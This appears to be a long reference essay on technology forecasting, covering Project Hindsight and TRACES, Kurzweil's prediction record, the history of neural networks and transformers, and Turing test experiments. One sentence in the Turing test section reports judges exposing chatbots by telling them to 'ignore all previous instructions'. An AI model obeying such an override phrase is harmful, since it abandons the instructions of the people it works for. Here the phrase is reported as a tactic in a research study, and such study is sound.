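The results agree with Price's picture of engineers building mostly on earlier engineering. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that in many cases recent science had done a "mop-up" job. Engineers already had something that worked fairly well, and scientists then explained exactly why, which helped the engineers improve it. Radar operators, for instance, had trouble separating signals from noise, which led mathematicians to work on the theory of filters, and better radars followed. Noisy torpedo propellers similarly led to studies of how bubbles form around the blades, and eventually to quieter torpedoes. Mokyr would say that the scientists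 were widening the base of a technique that people already used.

The study also found that a project can be hard to predict even when the means seem to be known. For three of the systems, the military had started development only after people assured it that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the teams found that some was missing. About 41% of the new ideas for the LANCE missile came after development had begun. For MINUTEMAN II, an improved version of an existing missile, the figure was 60%. Engineers had judged what was possible by extending their past experience, and had been too optimistic. They still got the missiles to work. The missing pieces were mostly small, and engineers who knew exactly what they needed could usually find them.

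### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, had reason to dislike these results, and it commissioned its own study from a research institute in Chicago. The study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), follows five civilian innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites (used for memory in early computers), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way to study unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas).

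The researchers went back much further than the Hindsight teams, with some charts starting in the 1850s. Their history of ferrites begins with work on the chemistry of crystals in 1895, covers magnetism, ceramics and telecommunications, and ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers first used ferrites commercially. About 70% of the 341 events they recorded were what they called non-mission research, which scientists had done for the sake of knowledge. The National Science Foundation concluded that all five innovations had originated in this research.

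| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | US Department of Defense | US National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 weapons and other military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| Number of events | 710 | 341 |
| Research with no practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |

### Why the two counts disagree

The most obvious difference is how far back the researchers looked. The Hindsight teams found that research aimed at a practical problem took about nine years to be used in a weapon, while some undirected research took twenty years or more. But they counted only research from 1945 onward, and development of the BULLPUP missile began in 1954, so for that missile an undirected discovery had at most nine years to get noticed.

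We can estimate how much this matters from the TRACES figures. About 30% of the non-mission research behind an innovation was complete thirty years before it, and about 70% was complete twenty years before. For research with a practical mission, only 38% was complete at twenty years. A study that looked back only twenty years would therefore have missed a much larger share of the non-mission research.

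The following calculation is this reference's own. In TRACES, about 70% of events were non-mission research, 20% were mission-oriented research and 10% were development. Assume that all the development happened in the last twenty years. A twenty-year look-back would then find

- 0.30 × 70 = 21 non-mission events,
- 0.62 × 20 ≈ 12 mission-oriented events, and
- 10 development events

for every hundred in the full study. The share of non-mission research falls from 70% to about 48%. With a ten-year look-back, and the same assumption about development, it falls to about 37%. A short look-back therefore explains a good part of the disagreement, but it doesn't get anywhere near 0.3%.

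Much of the remaining difference between Hindsight and TRACES probably comes from the choice of cases. The Hindsight teams compared each weapon with an older one that did the same job and counted only what was new, so they left out any science the two had in common. Two successive missiles both depend on Newton's laws, for example, but comparing them won't show it. TRACES has the opposite bias. It covered only five innovations, and two of them, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are research tools, so it is unsurprising that they came out of science.

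The researchers also sorted events by why people did the work. This helps an agency decide how to spend its budget, but it is much less useful for judging whether a technology had to wait for a discovery. The research on germanium at Bell Labs, for example, had a mission, but it was still physics, and there would have been no transistor without it.

The Hindsight teams also counted every event once, so the invention of the transistor had the same weight as a new way of making a small part. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering knew that this was misleading. It pointed out that when basic science contributed to a weapon, the contribution tended to be large, as with nuclear warheads and solid-state electronics. It thought it very unlikely that people who wanted a smaller amplifier would have invented the transistor without knowing any quantum theory. It also warned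 readers not to take its results as a verdict on basic research, which it said it had not properly studied.

Each agency got an answer that suited it. Defense Department staff did most of the tracing for Hindsight and found that the department had directly paid for over 85% of the new knowledge in its weapons. The head of the team for MINUTEMAN II admitted that companies, which had a profit motive, had been quicker than universities and government laboratories to send in evidence of their contributions. The Chicago researchers worked closely with National Science Foundation staff. Neither group looked at failures, so neither can say how often projects failed because the science they needed was missing.

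Hindsight at least seems to have been fairly repeatable. Two teams separately studied the same torpedo. One examined nearly 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other team's events.

### Which look-back a forecaster needs

TRACES gives the better account of where technology ultimately comes from, but a forecaster doesn't need to know that to predict when a technology will arrive. A discovery made fifty years ago can't delay the technology, so the forecaster has to know which discoveries are still missing. For a forecast fifteen years ahead, the useful comparison is with what inventors had to learn in the last fifteen years before a device worked. Hindsight's short look-back, usually regarded as its great weakness, is therefore about right.

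On that evidence, improving an existing machine takes many small new ideas, most of them technical, and hardly any new basic science. This supports the trend view, since Kurzweil's averaging works best under these conditions.

But the Hindsight teams chose systems that had predecessors, such as MINUTEMAN II, which followed MINUTEMAN I. Nobody has yet built a nanobot of the kind Kurzweil forecasts, so the first one won't be an improvement on an earlier model. For something that new, the history of the first transistor is probably a better guide than the history of MINUTEMAN II. Even TRACES suggests that some undirected research comes late, since about 15% of the undirected research it traced took place in the last ten years before the innovation.

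Researchers have tried at least once to repeat Hindsight. In *Enhancing Army Science and Technology*, Chait, Lyons and colleagues (2007) drew on their studies of the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. They followed each weapon from its first design to full production and asked what had made its development succeed. That question is more about how research is managed than about where it starts.

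### Patents and papers

In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used 4.8 million American patents and 32 million scientific papers to measure how many citations separate a patent from the nearest paper. A patent that cites a paper is at distance 1. A patent that cites no paper, but does cite a patent at distance 1, is at distance 2, and so on.

They found that 61% of patents lead back to a paper in this way, and that 80% of the papers cited by other scientists lead forward to at least one patent. The distance is usually two to four steps. Most patented inventions can therefore be traced to some science, but usually indirectly, which fits both Price's view and the National Science Foundation's.

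The distance between patents and science varies a lot by field. Molecular biology is among the patent classes closest to science, while patents for simple mechanical goods tend to be much further away. This fits Brooks's survey, in which research managers valued new results far more in biology and medicine than in physics.

*Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger et al., 2024) uses the same measure of distance and suggests that science makes patents more valuable. Patents closer to science are more novel, and more novel patents tend to be more valuable. Those closer to science are also riskier, with more of them ending up either nearly worthless or extremely valuable. Many people in the technology industry doubt that science adds value, and think that the valuable inventions come from practical engineering and from users.

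If inventions close to science vary more in value, they may also vary more in when they arrive, which would matter for forecasts. This is only a guess, because Watzinger and colleagues measured value and not dates, but it is what Armstrong and colleagues would expect of problems that need insight.

But a citation is weak evidence that an inventor needed a paper. Patent citations exist mainly to mark what is legally new about an invention, so a lawyer may add a paper the inventor never read, and an inventor may leave out the physics she learned as a student. The measure also omits unpatented inventions. Like TRACES, it shows that the science came first, but not that anybody was waiting for it.

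### Which inventions had to wait

"Technology first, theory later" is true of many inventions if "theory" means a full explanation. Steam engines ran before thermodynamics, and the Wrights flew before anyone had a usable theory of real wings. The claim is false of nuclear reactors. The transistor falls in between, since semiconductor physics came before it but the correct explanation of how it worked came afterwards.

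The claim is much weaker if it means that inventors need no discoveries. In each of the four cases, somebody had already noticed the effect the device would use: air pushes on a vacuum, curved surfaces lift, uranium splits, and currents in some crystals respond to small changes. People had known about lift for as long as they had watched birds, so only reactors had to wait for the effect to be discovered, because nobody knew about fission until 1938.

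So a forecaster should ask whether anyone has already observed the effect a technology would use. If so, engineers may well get it working before scientists can explain it. Their chances are best when they can test many versions cheaply, see quickly which is better and change the design freely. The Wrights could do all of this with a wind tunnel made from a box and a fan. The history is much less encouraging for medicine, where a trial can take years and researchers can't change the design of the human body. Jenner's successors already had a working vaccine, but they took most of a century to make another.

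## How Kurzweil's earlier forecasts turned out

Kurzweil's most detailed forecasts are in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which has separate chapters on life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. By his own count, 86% of what he wrote about 2009 was correct or nearly so. Independent volunteers accepted less than half of the predictions in that chapter, and a larger group of volunteers judged most of the predictions for 2019 false.

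### The 2009 chapter

Armstrong and colleagues divided the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer got the statements in a different random order, so nobody could pick out the easy or ridiculous ones. One person graded all 172 and another only 10. The volunteers made 531 assessments in total, of which 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". In the remaining 11% the volunteer couldn't decide.

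*Assessing Kurzweil* gives the grading rules. Volunteers could accept anything that came true by 2011, because Kurzweil seemed to have fitted many forecasts into a round ten years, but they were not to give him the benefit of the doubt over vague wording. A statement counted as true only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have used it to their advantage. The rules did not penalize obvious forecasts, so "computers will get faster" would have scored as well as a surprising one.

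A second group of volunteers, on the website Youtopia, graded more harshly, marking 57% of the statements false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues give these results less weight because the volunteers could choose which statements to grade.

Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people would harvest spare computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers. It's hard to say how impressive the score is, because nobody asked other well-informed people in 1999 to forecast the same things. Some statements also look easy to get right. One volunteer, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, pointed out that Kurzweil wrongly expected "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel but got credit for adding that local roads would still be conventional. The volunteer admitted that hindsight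 may make such statements look easier than they were.

### Why Kurzweil's own score is so much higher

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He had scored 102 out of 108 in another count.

The different totals explain some of the gap, but they can't explain most of it. If one forecast fails and three others depend on it, a person who splits the text finely counts four failures where Kurzweil might count one. But even if all 127 of Kurzweil's successes were real and the 25 extra statements in the volunteers' list were all false, he would still have scored 127/172, or 74%.

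Lateness explains even less. Kurzweil says he made his forecasts for decades rather than exact years, and he calls a forecast "essentially correct" if it was only a few years from coming true. The volunteers also allowed him two extra years. If he didn't count his 12 "essentially correct" forecasts as successes, his success rate by his own count would still be 78%.

Most of the gap seems to come from how he reads his own wording. He had forecast that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counts this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small iPods as pins. He says most portable computers had no keyboard, if one includes cameras and music players. He counts three-dimensional chips as "commonly used" because manufacturers stacked circuits in image sensors. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* quotes a passage in which Kurzweil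 treats each core of a processor as a separate computer, which helps him reach the dozen computers he expected people to wear or carry.

Some of these readings are fair. In 1999 "personal computer" didn't rule out a phone, and Kurzweil is right that old forecasts shouldn't be graded by today's marketing categories. He also complains that critics pick out his failures, and cites one who listed five supposed errors and only three successes. But he resolves nearly every doubtful phrase in his own favour. Someone told in 1999 that computers would be embedded in clothing probably wouldn't have pictured a phone in a pocket. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* makes a similar complaint about his 2005 forecast that computers would "disappear" by 2010.

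Armstrong and colleagues conclude that people should trust Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing more than his personal judgement. He rarely admits to a mistake in his self-assessment, which suggests that he doesn't learn much from his errors. This matters because he often cites his record as a reason to believe the dates he now predicts.

### The 2019 chapter

Armstrong ran a larger test of the 2019 chapter, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers who made 3,078 assessments between them. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results, which were much worse:

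| Grade | Forecasts for 2009 | Forecasts for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and they marked all five false. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, so realistic that a caller could seem to be in the room. He had also expected a convincing artificial sense of touch over the whole body, which people would often prefer to the real thing.

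One of his best statements was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, while databases still recorded practically everything they did. That was far from obvious in 1999. However, the highest-scoring statement was a more obvious one, that a human underclass would continue to exist.

A few of the failures had little to do with technology. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to be remote by 2019. The software existed, but people preferred to meet in person. When the pandemic kept them at home in 2020, both forecasts came true for a while without any new invention.

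### Did the forecasts fail for lack of discoveries?

If missing discoveries were the main reason Kurzweil's forecasts failed, he should have done best with technologies that needed only known methods. The table below sorts twelve forecasts from the 1999 book by what each technology still lacked at the time. It is an illustration, not a test, because anyone sorting these forecasts today already knows which ones failed, and someone else could choose a different twelve.

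| Forecast | Due | What was missing in 1999 | Result by the due date | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most portable computers have no keyboard | 2009 | Known means | Disputed | True of phones and tablets |
| Roads that guide cars are in use for long-distance travel | 2009 | Known means | No | No, driverless cars rely on their own sensors |
| An affordable computer matches the brain's computing power | 2019 | Known means | No | Still short by most measures |
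| Watches, jewellery and clothes that diagnose illness are widely used | 2019 | Known means | Partly, as some watches could detect an irregular heartbeat | Common for a few conditions |
| People create most text by dictation | 2009 | Design idea | No | The software is accurate, but most people still type |
| Telephones that translate speech are in common use | 2009 | Design idea | Barely, as the first phone apps had just appeared | A standard feature of many new phones |
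| Neural networks and genetic algorithms do most computing | 2019 | Design idea | Partly, as neural networks were in wide use | Neural networks dominate new data centres |
| Phone calls routinely include 3D images projected into the eyes | 2019 | Design idea | No | No |
| Artificial touch over the whole body is fully convincing | 2019 | Design idea | No | No |
| Three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes are prevalent | 2019 | Design idea | No | No |
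| Engineers have demonstrated machines built atom by atom with their own computers | 2009 | Design idea | No | No |
| Life expectancy is over 100 | 2019 | System knowledge | No, about 79 in the US | About 79 in the US |

Most of the twelve forecasts failed, although none needed a new law of nature. Of the four that needed only known means, two were at least arguably or partly true on time. Of the seven that needed a design idea, two were partly true, one of them only barely. The discovery-first view predicts this pattern, but the evidence is very weak because regrading a single forecast would noticeably change the comparison.

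The forecasts that needed only known methods failed for different reasons. Kurzweil expected computing power to grow faster than it did. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares his figure for the brain, 20 million billion calculations per second, with the roughly 11 trillion that a well-equipped Apple iMac Pro could do, which is about 1,800 times too few. A machine built around several graphics cards would have done better for the money, but would still have fallen far short. At one doubling every sixteen months, closing the 1,800-fold gap would take only about eleven doublings (log₂ 1,800 ≈ 10.8), or a little over fourteen years, so the forecast would come true in about 2033.

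Such a calculation would not have helped with the forecast about roads. In 1997 American researchers demonstrated cars that steered themselves along a stretch of motorway fitted with magnets, so the method worked. But governments didn't pay to convert ordinary motorways, and engineers eventually developed cars that could steer themselves without special roads. A technology can work and still go unused because it costs too much or because people find another way to get what they want.

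Kurzweil's method worked best on chess. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he expected a computer to defeat the world champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess programs already played well by searching through possible moves, and they improved fairly steadily as faster machines let them search further. Programmers still had plenty to invent, but they could measure their progress against human players and extrapolate from it.

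Among the forecasts that needed a design idea, those about software have turned out better than those about hardware. Speech recognition, translation and neural networks all work well now. Displays that replace the phone, artificial touch, nanotube circuits and atom-by-atom machines are still not in common use or don't exist. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* similarly wrote in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software. The commenter also doubted that anyone could have foreseen modern translation by extrapolating the progress of the translation methods of 1999.

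Kurzweil expected software to do things that the methods of the day couldn't do, and programmers later found methods that could. This partly supports his view that one needn't know which breakthrough is coming. But he got no useful date from that view, since machine translation took much longer than he expected.

The contrast between software and hardware also fits the earlier history, since programmers can test ideas even more easily than the Wright brothers could test wings. An engineer has to build a new kind of nanotube circuit to test it, and a doctor may wait decades to learn whether a treatment has lengthened people's lives. The health forecast in the table that came closest was about watches, which are small computers.

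### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Twelve of Kurzweil's forecasts are a tiny sample from a single forecaster. *The Year 2000* (1967) provides a better one. In it, Herman Kahn, a military strategist who became the best-known futurist of his day, and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of experts which of the forecasts in "The Year 2000" had come true. Eight judges independently graded each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% met that standard.

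Albright also divided the list into nine fields, including health, materials, aerospace, defence and transport. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field.

The judges gave their best marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. They gave their four worst marks to the forecasts of human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and excavation, and a cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

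Albright explains the success of the computing forecasts much as Kurzweil would. Computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had a trend to extend. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped keep the trend going. The success of these forecasts is good evidence for the trend view within computing, and Kurzweil had no part in making them.

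There is reason to doubt Kurzweil's forecasts outside computing. He argues that medicine is turning into an information technology, which would make it as predictable as computing, and cites the falling price of reading DNA. But extending that price trend only predicts when people will be able to afford a genome. It doesn't predict when hibernation or a life of 120 years will be possible, because those depend on what the rest of the body does. Albright's results show only that Kahn and Wiener had no comparable trend to rely on in 1967, not that health must remain hard to forecast.

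Some of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, like some of Kurzweil's, failed for reasons other than missing knowledge. Hibernation does need system knowledge that biologists still lack. However, engineers already knew how to dig a very large hole with a nuclear bomb, but people objected to the fallout. Missile defense is difficult partly because the other side keeps improving its missiles.

Muehlhauser warns that many of the forecasts were ambiguous and that nobody knows how other experts of 1967 would have done. He is more confident that Kahn and Wiener were too sure of themselves, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the list. The futurist Andy Hines, who had found that his own and his colleagues' predictions were about 67% accurate, also graded the hundred forecasts. He concluded that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close. The result therefore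 depends fairly little on who grades the forecasts, even when the grader is a futurist.

### Twenty years away

Forecasters of human-level AI have had no trend like the price of computing to extrapolate. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 dated predictions, drawn from 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Forecasters most often said human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. The pattern was the same in predictions that had already failed and in those whose dates still lay ahead.

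If forecasters in 1970 say a goal is twenty years away and forecasters in 1990 say the same, they probably aren't measuring progress toward it, since the remaining time should have shrunk. Twenty years may just be a comfortable choice, near enough to interest readers but too far off for anyone to check soon.

However, Armstrong and colleagues' finding that experts' dates were about as scattered as everybody else's rests on a misread spreadsheet, an error Grace (2016) traced in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column they used to identify experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or a philosophical argument, and Kurzweil was in both of the resulting groups.

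Armstrong then compared the predictions by the forecasters' occupation. Grace gives his figures for the share who put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away:

- 54% of researchers working specifically on human-level AI;
- 47% of futurists;
- 27% of other AI researchers;
- 13% of everybody else.

It was 36% across all the groups. The data are sparse, but the people most committed to the idea of human-level AI seem to have been more optimistic than AI researchers in general. After the correction, people in at least the first three groups still tended to name a date about twenty years away.

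In 1999, Kurzweil gave 2029 as his date, and he has not moved it as it has drawn closer. He deserves some credit for that, whatever one thinks of his reasons.

### Right about the technology, wrong about the date

Kurzweil's record doesn't closely fit either of two theories his readers hold about his timing. Some think that his forecasts are basically right but about ten years early, so most of the 2019 chapter should be true by 2029. Others suspect that everything takes twice as long as he expects, which would move that date to 2039. The chess forecast, however, was a year too cautious. Translating telephones were due in 2009 but didn't become a standard feature of leading phones until the mid-2020s. Carbon nanotube circuits are seven years overdue and still show no sign of replacing silicon.

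Even when a technology arrives later than forecast, its arrival shows that it was possible and that people wanted it enough to build it, which critics had sometimes denied. But a forecast without a date is not very informative, because almost anything that physics permits might be built eventually. Kurzweil himself writes that most inventors fail because they get the timing wrong, not because they can't make their gadgets work. A company that had relied on his book to launch a translating telephone in 2009 would probably have gone bankrupt for that reason.

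His forecasts about ageing have slipped the most. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2025 he had pushed the date back 21 years, to about 2032.

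## Whether AI needed a theory of the mind

Programs that hold a conversation, translate and write software arrived in the early 2020s, when neuroscientists still couldn't explain how people do any of these things. Kurzweil had expected the explanation to come first. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the two men each argued why they would win a wager on the Turing test. Kurzweil predicted that researchers would work out how the brain operates "well within thirty years" and build a machine on the same principles. The machine would learn basic language before reading all of human literature and millions of websites. Today's chatbots instead learned language from the text their developers trained them on.

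### From neurons to chatbots

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, each of which adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on the result. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed such units in 1943 as a simplified model of nerve cells. Developers train a network by measuring its error on an example and changing every weight slightly to reduce it:

new weight = old weight − η × (∂error/∂weight)

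where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate these changes, became popular after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986. It didn't come from studying the brain. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, complained in 1989 that real neurons seem to have no way of sending the error signals backwards. Neuroscience did more for image recognition, because David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments on the visual cortex of cats suggested how to arrange the layers of early vision networks.

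For about the next quarter of a century, neural networks lacked enough data and computing power. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained one on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15% of the test images, compared with 26% for the next-best system. They used some newer techniques, but most of the design was more than twenty years old. This is probably the best evidence in the history of AI for Kurzweil's trend view, since cheaper computing made an old idea work.

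The next big design idea was the transformer, which a group at Google published in 2017 as a way to translate text. Its central operation is called attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. It scores the other words by comparing their keys with the word's query, turns the scores into proportions (the softmax step), and blends the values in those proportions. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, stops the scores from getting too large. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the network can draw mostly on "trophy" when it processes "it". Earlier language networks mostly read one word after another, but a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

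The attention mechanism came from work on machine translation, not from the psychology of attention or a theory of language. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, reported in 2020 that certain variations on it worked better than others. He credited "divine benevolence" and offered no explanation.

Developers then trained transformers to predict the next word in enormous collections of text. Claude Shannon had used a similar exercise in 1951, when he had people guess the next letter of a passage to measure how predictable English is. The newer idea was that the single task of predicting text could teach a network many skills, because a network that has learned some physics will predict a physics textbook better. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

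Making the networks bigger took known means. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average prediction error, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model became. With the original constants (E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens should have an error of about 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the error to about 1.81. Other researchers have corrected the constants, but the pattern of small, steady gains has held up.

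The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings as the reward, and the raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had rewarded a model mainly for getting the right final answer, and that the model's score on an American mathematics contest rose from 16% to 71% as it learned to write out long chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning drew partly on psychologists' experiments on how animals learn from rewards. Computer science later informed the study of the brain in turn, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in 1997 that certain dopamine neurons fire much like the error signal in a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

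| Step | What it required | What the study of brains and behaviour contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | A design idea, then decades of known means | A rough model of the neuron, and the layout of early vision networks |
| Transformer | A design idea | Almost nothing |
| Training on text | A design idea, carried out with known means | Almost nothing |
| Scaling | Known means | Nothing |
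| Reinforcement learning | A design idea, then known means | The principle of learning from reward |

None of these steps needed a new law of nature or a theory of how people think. During training, the models learned from text the grammar and facts that programmers had once tried to write down by hand, and nobody had to understand that knowledge first. To his credit, Kurzweil expected something like this. In 1991, according to TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today*, he said that perhaps 80 to 90% of the brain was devoted to recognising patterns and acquiring skills, and in 2002 he rejected the idea of programming intelligence "link by link". But he couldn't have predicted the year of the transformer from a graph of computing power, and his timetable for brain science turned out to have little to do with when chatbots arrived.

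### A five-minute Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, have tested several of these systems. In their earlier experiments, a judge chatted with one hidden partner at a time. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that the best version of GPT-4 was judged to be human in just under 50% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for real people.

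Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, moved to the harder version that Turing described. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for five minutes, and then said which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and each played four rounds as judge and four as the hidden human. The table shows how often judges picked the program as the human, using figures from the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

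| Program | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person would have identified the human half the time. These judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, so they were picking up on a real difference but were wrong about which partner sounded human.

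The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers chose it after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a 1960s script that mostly turns people's statements back into questions. GPT-4.5 could write working software, so this result suggests the test is a poor measure of intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is.

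The judges also went fairly easy on the programs, making small talk in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried it. In a repeat with 205 new participants and longer games of fifteen minutes, judges still chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%, according to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

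### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

The loser of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor must pay $20,000 to a charity, the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out, are much tougher than Jones and Bergen's. A committee picks three judges and three human contestants. Each judge interviews all four candidates, including the computer, for two hours apiece, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to pass in two ways:

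- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

A real person could easily fail such a trial. Suppose each judge has a 67% chance of recognising a person as human, as in the 2024 experiment, and the judges decide independently. The chance that at least two of them get it right is

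3p² − 2p³ = 3(0.67)² − 2(0.67)³ ≈ 75%

A perfect imitation of a person would do no better. It would also pass the ranking test only somewhat more than half the time, and more than half only because ties count in its favour. But Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and he can ask for sessions before that year if he raises the money. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can refuse to hold more than two of these early sessions. The rules require at least three trials per session but don't set the number the computer must pass, so the committee will have to decide.

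A five-minute test doesn't settle the bet. When the University of Reading announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, people wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning. Kurzweil (2014) replied in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* that this was premature, because naive judges are easy to fool in five minutes. He also objected that the chatbot pretended to be a 13-year-old who spoke English as a second language, which excused its mistakes. Jones and Bergen's slangy introvert is a milder version of the same trick. In two hours, a judge could teach the candidate a new game, return to something it said an hour earlier, or work through a long problem with it.

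The evidence so far weakens Kapor's argument more than his side of the bet. He thought a computer couldn't pass because most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people never write it down. In his view, a machine could read every book and still not know how anything feels, so a smart judge would expose it by asking about the experiences that matter most to people. But questions about human experience were among the least effective that Jones and Bergen's judges asked. People have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, and a language model can imitate that writing. Kapor could still be right about two-hour interviews with expert judges, which nobody has yet tested under his rules.

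The bet was still open in late 2026. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus who would win. By October 2025, 525 people had answered, and they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. On a similar question about a long test with well-informed judges, the median forecast was May 2029, close to the bet's deadline.

### Is machine learning alchemy?

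By 2017 neural networks were beating other methods at many tasks, and some researchers were embarrassed by how little they could explain. That December, in a speech accepting a prize he shared with Benjamin Recht, Ali Rahimi of Google told the field's main conference that machine learning had become "alchemy". He credited the alchemists with inventing metallurgy and ways to dye cloth and make glass, but said they had also believed they could turn metals into gold. He didn't mind alchemy in a photo-sharing app, but he objected to it in systems that affect health care and public debate.

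Rahimi's best example was an engineer whose model stopped working after somebody on another team changed how the software rounded numbers. The model's error jumped from under 25% to about 99.97%. Rahimi also complained about batch normalisation, a popular technique that makes networks train faster. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", but Rahimi said nobody really knew what that was.

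Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, publicly disagreed, arguing that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. He cited the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He said researchers had neglected neural networks for over ten years because the theory was weak, despite plenty of evidence that the networks worked.

Some of LeCun's examples are better than others. Radio did come before information theory, as he says, but Heinrich Hertz had produced radio waves to test James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism before anyone sent a message with them. Turing had likewise published a mathematical theory of computation in 1936, before anyone built an electronic general-purpose computer. LeCun's point about neural networks is much better because it describes what happened. If researchers had insisted on a theory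 first, they would have had to give up the approach that worked.

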